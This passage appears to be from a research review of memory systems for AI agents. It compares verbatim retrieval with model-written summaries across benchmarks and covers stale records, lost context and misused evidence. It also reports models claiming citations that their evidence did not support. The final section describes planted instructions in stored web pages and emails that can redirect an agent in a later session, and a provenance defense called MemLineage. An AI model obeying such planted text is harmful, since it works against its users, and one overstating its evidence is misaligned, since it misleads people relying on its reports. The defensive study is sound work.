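TM scored 35.2% on 776 questions about the change histories of software projects, below the full-history method's 39.2%. The rule sometimes left out changes needed to answer the question. A rule based on shared words and nearby steps takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it misses relevant evidence that uses other words and is far from the starting points.

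### True Memory: similarity scores and a reranker

Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, argue that a system shouldn't decide what matters in a conversation before it knows the question. Their True Memory stores messages word for word in a single database file. A keyword search and a similarity search each produce a ranked list, and a program combines the two. Apart from some adjustments, a message's score is

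score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + similarity rank).

A message that ranks first in one list scores 1/61, or about 0.016, if it is missing from the other list, and 1/61 + 1/65, or about 0.032, if it ranks fifth there. The program passes the top 100 candidates to a reranker, a small model that reads each message together with the question and scores how well they match. By default, the ten best go to the answering model.

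The reranker scores each message separately, so, like similarity search, it can't detect that segment 6 makes segment 3 out of date. True Memory also produces summaries in the background, so the answering model may receive these as well as copies of the original text. It lowers the summaries' scores when a question asks for details.

On LoCoMo, the best version scored 93.0%, the same as giving the answering model the entire conversation. An early version missed 357 questions, but the same model answered 330 of them correctly when Adler and Zehavi gave it the full conversation. They conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval rather than storage. This was almost bound to be true of their own system, which stored every message and so could only fail at finding or using them.

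Their largest experiment combined seven embedding models with eight reranking options, including no reranking. Accuracy on LoCoMo ranged only from 89.9% to 93.1% across the 56 combinations. They take this as evidence that the overall design matters more than its components. But all 56 versions stored the original messages, so the experiment doesn't compare original text with rewritten text.

In normal use, True Memory scores each message for how new, important and surprising it is, and discards those below a threshold. The researchers turned this filter off for every benchmark because the tests reward remembering everything, so the published scores don't apply to the system with its filter on. A message that the filter discards is as unrecoverable as a fact that a summary omits.

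### TierMem: summaries first, then the log

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that stores the raw conversation in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens. A model writes summaries of each page, and every summary carries the page's identifier. Similarity search finds the summaries closest to the question, and a small model called the router judges whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the program opens the linked pages, and the system can search for other pages up to three times.

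To train the router, the researchers answered each practice question once from summaries and once from raw pages. They labeled a question as needing the log if only the raw pages produced a correct answer. Further training rewarded correct routing and penalized unnecessary log lookups. On LoCoMo, the router sent 39% of questions to the log, including 72% of those that needed it.

TierMem stores the log exactly but doesn't guarantee that the answering model receives exact text. When TierMem opens a page, a model reads it and writes out the relevant facts, each with a supporting quotation. A program then searches the pages for each quotation to identify its source. If the program finds no match, it assigns the fact to a page that shares keywords with the fact, whereas VerbatimRAG would reject the quotation. The answering model works from these extracts, so it could receive a miscopied booking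 reference linked to the correct page.

The researchers ran the same system in three ways, with the same answering model. The token counts and times are for LoCoMo:

| Evidence used | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 67.8% | 260 | 1.2 seconds |
| Summaries, then the log if needed | 85.1% | 75.2% | 3,980 | 6.8 seconds |
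| Log for every question | 87.3% | 80.8% | 7,398 | 17.2 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues report that routing reduces input tokens by 54.1% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations. That figure excludes the 584 tokens per question that the router itself reads. Including them lowers the saving to 46.2%, though the router is a small model, so its tokens probably cost less than the answering model's.

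Accuracy was 85.1% with links from summaries to pages and 83.6% with an ordinary keyword search of the log instead. On questions where both versions opened the log, the linked version got a net six more right. It also got a net six more right on questions where neither version opened the log and the links could have had no effect. The links' benefit on the log questions is therefore no larger than what seems to be random variation.

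### Exact text compared with rewritten text

TierMem's results come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of memory. Using the log for every question raised accuracy by 11.8 points on LoCoMo and 13.0 on LongMemEval. But the log version read 28 times as many tokens on LoCoMo and could search repeatedly, so exact wording doesn't account for the whole gain.

Zhu and colleagues classified all 378 errors that the summary-only version made on LoCoMo. In 156 cases, the retrieved summaries didn't contain the answer. In another 109, they had replaced the necessary detail with something more general, such as "her home country" for Sweden. Together, these account for 70% of the errors. In one case, a summary recorded that a woman had recommended a fantasy series to a friend but omitted the title, which was the answer to the question.

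The summaries worked better than the raw log for some questions. The researchers count 15.4% of LoCoMo questions as answerable from the raw log but not from the summaries, yet the overall gain from using the raw log was only 11.8 points. The raw log must therefore have failed where the summaries succeeded on at least 3.6% of all questions, or about 55.

Other studies compare ordinary similarity search over original text with memories that a model has rewritten. Their results conflict:

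| Study | Test | Original text | Rewritten memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Zehavi | LoCoMo, accuracy | 86.2 | Mem0 61.4, Supermemory 65.4, EverMemOS 94.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, using published figures | LoCoMo, accuracy | 63.3 | Mem0 65.3, LangMem 73.4, Nemori 79.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | AMA-Bench, accuracy | 36.5 | Mem0 24.3, rolling summary 36.1, A-Mem 38.8 |

On LoCoMo, Mem0 scores similarly in both studies, but the scores for searching the original text differ by 23 points. Whether original text appears to outperform Mem0 therefore depends largely on how well the researchers built the search. Passage length, the number of passages returned and the strictness of the grading could all contribute to the difference.

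Adler and Zehavi describe True Memory as roughly 30 points ahead of every system that extracts information at storage, but they put EverMemOS in that group, and in their own table it beat True Memory by 1.5 points. This result shows that a system can rewrite conversations and still score very well. Rewriting may not have caused the lead, because EverMemOS also uses a graph database and a much larger model to compute vectors. On LongMemEval, True Memory answered only four more of the 500 questions correctly than an ordinary similarity search over original text.

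On AMA-Bench, exact text wasn't enough on its own. Five exact passages chosen by similarity scored about the same as a rolling summary of up to 1,500 words. Five larger blocks of text chosen by keywords scored 46.1%, and TM scored 69.8%, partly because it supplied much more text. Mem0 barely beat giving the model no history, which scored 21.9%. This may be due more to using a memory designed for conversations on records of tool use than to rewriting in general.

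### Where rewriting helps

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest argument for rewriting in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*. An agent's history contains many near-duplicate passages, so similarity search tends to return several versions of one event and miss the small change that matters. Their system, xMemory, extracts individual facts and groups them. It retrieves facts first, then adds an original passage only if that makes the answering model less uncertain.

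With GPT-5 nano answering LoCoMo questions, xMemory had an average F1 of 50.0, compared with 38.9 for similarity search over original text. All four of the other memory methods they tested that reorganize or compress the history also beat the original text. Much of the difference came from questions about time:

| Type of question | Original text | LightMem | A-Mem | Nemori | xMemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
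| About time | 29.1 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| Needing one piece of evidence | 46.4 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 51.7 | 52.6 |

This is likely because a model can replace "last year" with an actual date when it writes the memory. When a system returns the original text, the answering model has to work out the date itself, and it needs the date of the conversation to do so. On questions needing one piece of evidence, two of the rewriting systems did slightly worse than the original text. LightMem also averaged lower than the original text with each of two smaller answering models. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they partly reflect how each model phrased its reply.

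Rewriting also reduces the computation needed to answer each question, as TierMem's 260-token summaries show, but the rewriting itself takes time. In the shorter version of HaluMem, the five systems with recorded times took between 2 and 66 times as long to store the conversations as to search them. Mem0 needed 46 hours for storage and 42 minutes for retrieval. Rewriting is worthwhile when people ask many questions about the same history. For a log that an agent may never consult again, copying the text into a file takes much less computation.

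TierMem can delay some of the rewriting until a question shows which details are useful. After it finds an answer in the log, it can add that fact to the summaries, with a link to the page. The researchers ran the LoCoMo questions three times to test this. The number of questions TierMem could answer from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245 out of 1,540, the average number of tokens fell from 3,958 to 2,419, and accuracy hardly changed. This is a best case, because real users don't usually repeat all their questions.

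Merging is another advantage. After the traveler's train is cancelled, a good memory system could replace the old booking with a single entry for the 08:10 and QX7-91B, so the agent would have no outdated reference to confuse with the current one. But if that entry were the only record, the agent couldn't list every reference the trip has had. HaluMem's low updating scores also show that systems often fail to make the replacement. Linking the merged entry to both original segments would keep the current booking in one place and preserve the earlier reference.

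### Questions that need a total

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. To report how many times it opened a drawer, for example, an agent must find every relevant step and count them. Yang and colleagues found that TM's accuracy on AMA-Bench fell from 77% when an answer combined one to five events to 10% when it combined more than a hundred. Limited prompt space was only part of the problem. On 20 histories that a model could read in full, its accuracy on the same counting question still fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53.

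Their second system, TallyMem, adds a table with one row for each step. A program fills in the tool and the action, and a model adds the objects involved, the outcome and any changes. The model has to support each outcome with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the original observation. When a question arrives, a model writes a query that specifies which rows to count, list or group, and a program runs it over the whole table. The answering model receives the result and the numbers of the supporting steps, along with TM's original text.

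In a controlled test of 645 questions, TallyMem raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8%. Part of that gain came from a weakness in TM, whose built-in counter responds to "how many times" but not to "how often". On household tasks, TM correctly answered every "how many times" question but only 47% of the "how often" questions, although both asked for the same count. On the questions about software histories, TallyMem raised accuracy from 35.2% to 49.0%. Across all of AMA-Bench, where many questions don't involve totals, the gain was only 1.3 points.

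Yang and colleagues reviewed 148 TallyMem answers that the grader rejected even though the answering model had a computed result. The program had run every query correctly. The largest group of errors, 51, came from queries that didn't correctly express the question, and 36 of those selected the wrong events. A query for "drawer 1", for example, also matched drawer 10, so the program counted too many rows. Because the result lists the step numbers, a person or another program can look up those steps in the original log and find the mistake.

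## Errors that survive exact copying

An agent can receive an exact copy of a stored segment and still make a mistake. The system can pick the wrong segment, or return text that is outdated, misleading out of context, or was never true. The agent can also misread good evidence.

### Outdated text

In the train log, the cancellation in segment 6 made the reference in segment 3 outdated. If a system returns both segments, as OCR-Memory would tend to do with its low threshold, the agent gets a wrong reference along with the current one.

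Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the harm an outdated statement can do. They gave two small models four numbered statements per question and explained that a higher number replaces a lower one. With the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error gave the outdated value. The test is harsh because its facts are invented and the outdated value is often true in reality, so a model's general knowledge can favor it. In one question, the newest statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated one names Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it. General knowledge wouldn't favor one booking reference over another.

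A common remedy is to mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this by loading five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then asking nine models to act on what the systems returned. Two of the systems, Graphiti by default and Mem0 with its usual filter turned off, returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first every time. Agents took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because the returned text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out the marked records lowered it to zero.

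The filter works only if something marks the record. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Some updates are harder to handle because they never mention what they change. For example, a message about moving house can make stored commuting plans wrong. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such implicit updates. *PACMI* (2026) handles them by tracking which memories depend on one another, and it keeps outdated memories as historical records.

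The archive in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) answers a request with the original record word for word, a status line, and any newer record. A program could do the same for the train log by returning segment 3 with a note that segment 6 replaces it, followed by segment 6. The text stays exact because the note is separate from it.

### Repairing memory or re-reading the sources

When a memory consists of extracted facts, changing one document can affect every fact and summary a model derived from that document. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared repairing such a memory with rereading the current documents. Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, each with about seven billion parameters, listed patients' medications from short intensive-care records after Chu withdrew or replaced a document.

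One method kept no memory and put the current documents in the prompt. The others extracted facts in advance. When a document changed, "rebuild" recomputed the whole memory, while "local repair" recomputed only what came from that document. These methods put all their stored facts in the prompt, so a failed search couldn't cause an error.

No method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. This mainly confirms that the software worked, since each method had already removed the withdrawn document or the facts derived from it. Replacements were a better test. Chu doubled the strength of one drug in the records of 13 patients. With re-reading, both models reported the new strength for all 13. After a rebuild, Qwen reported it for 8 and Mistral for 9. After local repair, Qwen reported it for 9 and Mistral for 8. In all 18 failures, the new strength was in the prompt, but the model left it out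 of its answer.

Re-reading also led to omissions. When a correct list had to include the new strength and every other drug, re-reading succeeded for 9 patients with Qwen and 10 with Mistral, compared with 8 and 7 for local repair. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 19 other patients, re-reading again produced every new strength, but none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant.

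For the patients Chu had held back for testing, whose records were short, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens in total as re-reading. Chu then lengthened some records to about 10,000 tokens with documents the task didn't need. On these longer records, the memory methods used fewer tokens in total than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because many extractions hit an output limit and lost content. Re-reading only the pharmacy documents, the task's only permitted source, used the fewest tokens at every length, and at 10,000 tokens it used about a twentieth as many as re-reading everything.

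The cheapest method resembles locate-then-transcribe retrieval because it keeps the originals, selects among them and returns their exact text. But it selects by a fixed rule, and the records system had already identified every change. A retriever searching the train log would have to work out that segment 6 replaces segment 3.

Locate-then-transcribe retrieval is more likely to give the agent outdated text than a memory that correctly replaces old entries, because the log keeps every version, but HaluMem showed how often such replacements fail. It could return outdated text less often than similarity search over the same log, since a model that sees segments 3 and 6 together can leave out segment 3. The OCR-Memory experiments didn't test this. The index makes the error easier to trace, because a person who doubts an answer based on segment 3 can check the segments that follow it.

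### Missing context and misleading cuts

Suppose the train log continues. The agent asks whether to cancel the hotel, and the traveler replies, "No, leave it." The agent then asks whether to cancel the return train, and the traveler replies, "Yes, do that." The last reply doesn't specify what to cancel. If a retriever selects it along with the question about the hotel, the two exact copies together look like permission to cancel the hotel.

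In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) checked 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems, all made entirely of text copied from the article, and found that 30.3% were misleading or unclear. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" was separated from what it referred to. In 10.7%, a sentence or fragment depended on missing text, for example because it began with "but". In one summary, "More than 200 climbers have died" came directly before "to clean up the trash", although according to the article they had died trying to climb Mount Everest. The system that produced this summary copied parts of sentences, and it made more of these false connections than any other. The rates may not apply to agent logs, but Fetch also joins passages that were originally apart.

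A cut within a sentence can reverse its meaning. Suppose a tool result reads, "The ticket is refundable until 07:40 but not afterwards." A quotation that stops after "refundable" is exact, but it gives the wrong answer to a traveler who asks at noon. Returning whole segments prevents this, but the classifier in ACL-Verbatim and the recall spans in RecaLLM can stop at any word.

Models also tend to quote too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommends aspirin without saying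 when to start. When another model searched the same guideline sections for missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so most of the evidence was just outside the quotation.

Larger segments would include more of the surrounding text, but some of it would be irrelevant. *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents* (2025) argues for segments between a single turn and a whole session in length, much like the episodes Meng and colleagues use in EnSIMem. *Back to Basics* (2026) instead retrieves the single most relevant turn, so that surrounding text doesn't weaken the match.

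Another option is to search small segments and then fetch the neighbors of each match, which is easy with an index but uses more of the prompt. In two benchmarks used by *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), stored turns averaged 216 and 317 tokens, so 20 turns take roughly 4,300 to 6,300 tokens. Adding a neighbor on each side could triple that. Extra text can also lower accuracy. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the evidence limit from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was always present.

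The missing context may be several turns away. In an example from *ContextFact* (2026), Nate talks about his turtles in turn 3 and returns to them in turn 9, after five turns about Joanna's stuffed dog. Fetching one neighbor on each side of turn 9 would miss turn 3, while fetching six would also bring in all five turns about the dog. ContextFact avoids this by grouping related turns even when they aren't adjacent.

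A program can also add the speaker, time and index to each segment using a few tokens. A date helps the agent interpret "last year", but not "do that". A model could write a note explaining what the traveler agreed to, but this would take another model call and the note might be wrong.

Locate-then-transcribe retrieval is more likely to omit context than free-form generative retrieval, because a model that writes the evidence itself can state, for example, that a traveler agreed to cancel a return train. The index makes the missing context easier to trace and restore, since it shows where in the log to look for the rest of the exchange.

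### Evidence the agent misuses

The agent can receive the right segment, with all the context it needs, and still misstate it. In the clinical tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave a matching quotation for 645 claims. Of these, 54 went beyond the quotation by making a recommendation stronger, applying it to more patients, or presenting an association as a cause.

One remedy is to separate finding the relevant facts from choosing among them. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on the same kind of numbered, conflicting facts that Poikarayil and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini received the ten best search results for each question. It either answered directly or first listed every fact that matched the question, after which a model or a program chose the newest. There were 100 questions at each of four history lengths, from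 6,000 to 262,000 tokens:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| List matching facts, then a model chooses the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| List matching facts, then a program chooses the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

All three methods used the same search results, so better retrieval can't explain the gain. Most of it came from listing the facts first, and using a program to choose added only two points. But the listing methods also used a different prompt, output format and sampling setting from the direct method, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

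For the train log, the model would list segments 3 and 6, and a program would choose 6 because it has the higher index. The program should also copy the reference directly from segment 6. In Reddy and Challaram's system, the model writes out the value for each listed fact and could garble it. The rule for choosing a segment also has to suit the question. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, choosing the newest fact gave 26 correct answers, compared with 29 for answering directly, a difference that could be chance. One of the questions it got wrong was about a previous state, so the newest value was incorrect.

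An agent can also give a correct answer that its evidence doesn't support. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had two models examine 64 saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. Some agents had used labels such as "in-3" to note which inputs an action was based on. The models had to find the earlier records containing a certain value, such as an account number, and identify which of them the agent had cited.

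In 28 cases, answering the citation question required a table linking the labels to the records. Without it, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every location of the value in all 64 cases, but in 26 of the 28 it made a claim about the citation that the evidence couldn't support. Of those claims, 22 happened to be right, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 such claims, of which 12 were right.

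With the table, Sonnet gave correct, supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. An ordinary program that looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly, and without the table it correctly reported when it couldn't answer. Code is therefore better than a model at finding which record a label refers to.

Locate-then-transcribe retrieval probably has little effect on how often an agent misuses what it receives, but it makes such mistakes easier to trace. If the program saves the indices it fetched for each answer, it preserves the kind of link that was missing in those 28 cases. If the saved indices show that the program fetched only segment 6, an answer of QX7-19B must be the agent's own mistake. However, the indices show only what the agent received, so they can't confirm what it relied on.

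### False and planted text

A log can contain false statements. If the agent had wrongly told the traveler in segment 4 that the seat was 14G, a later fetch would return that mistake exactly, and the agent might treat it as confirmation. Logs also contain text from web pages, emails and documents that outsiders wrote. Some of that text may be instructions meant to misuse the agent, and retrieval can bring them back in a much later session.

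*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses planted text by tracking where each memory came from. Each approved writer, such as the user or the agent, has a cryptographic key and signs the entries it adds. At retrieval, a program discards entries without a valid signature, which catches text that someone has altered or added without permission. But a signature identifies only the writer, so if the agent summarizes a hostile web page and signs the summary, the summary passes this check.

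MemLineage therefore also links each new entry to the earlier ones that were in the agent's context at the time. Every link has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for external text, and the level of a new entry *c* is

trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over all linked entries *p* with weight above τ,

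where τ is a threshold. A summary that draws heavily on an external page is therefore untrusted, and so is a later plan that draws heavily on the summary. If no link exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted, so the defense can fail when the system underestimates a link.

The agent can still read untrusted entries, which carry a label. Before a sensitive action such as a bank transfer, a program checks whether untrusted text supplied an important detail, such as the recipient. If so, the program can refuse the action, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

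In a scripted test with three kinds of planted text, signatures alone stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. In six banking tests that the researchers designed to be easy to attack, every attack succeeded against an agent with no defense or with signatures alone, and none succeeded against MemLineage. The tests were small, and the scripted attacks didn't adapt to the defense.

Tracking where a statement came from doesn't reveal that it is false or outdated if the source is trusted. Shen and colleagues point out that the withdrawn policies in their tests would pass any provenance check, because the organization had written them itself. The agent's mistake about seat 14G could pass too. To catch it, someone would have to compare segment 4 with the original tool result, which is still in the log as segment 3.

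Exact copying makes a planted instruction more likely to reach the agent intact, because a model rewriting the evidence might leave the instruction out. But rewriting can also preserve the instruction's effect while hiding its origin. A fetched segment is easier to trace because it has one known source, and the program can attach that source's trust label without estimating how much each source influenced the text. The retrieval model also reads the planted text, which might change which segments it selects, but in OCR-Memory the text can't make it write anything except relevance labels.
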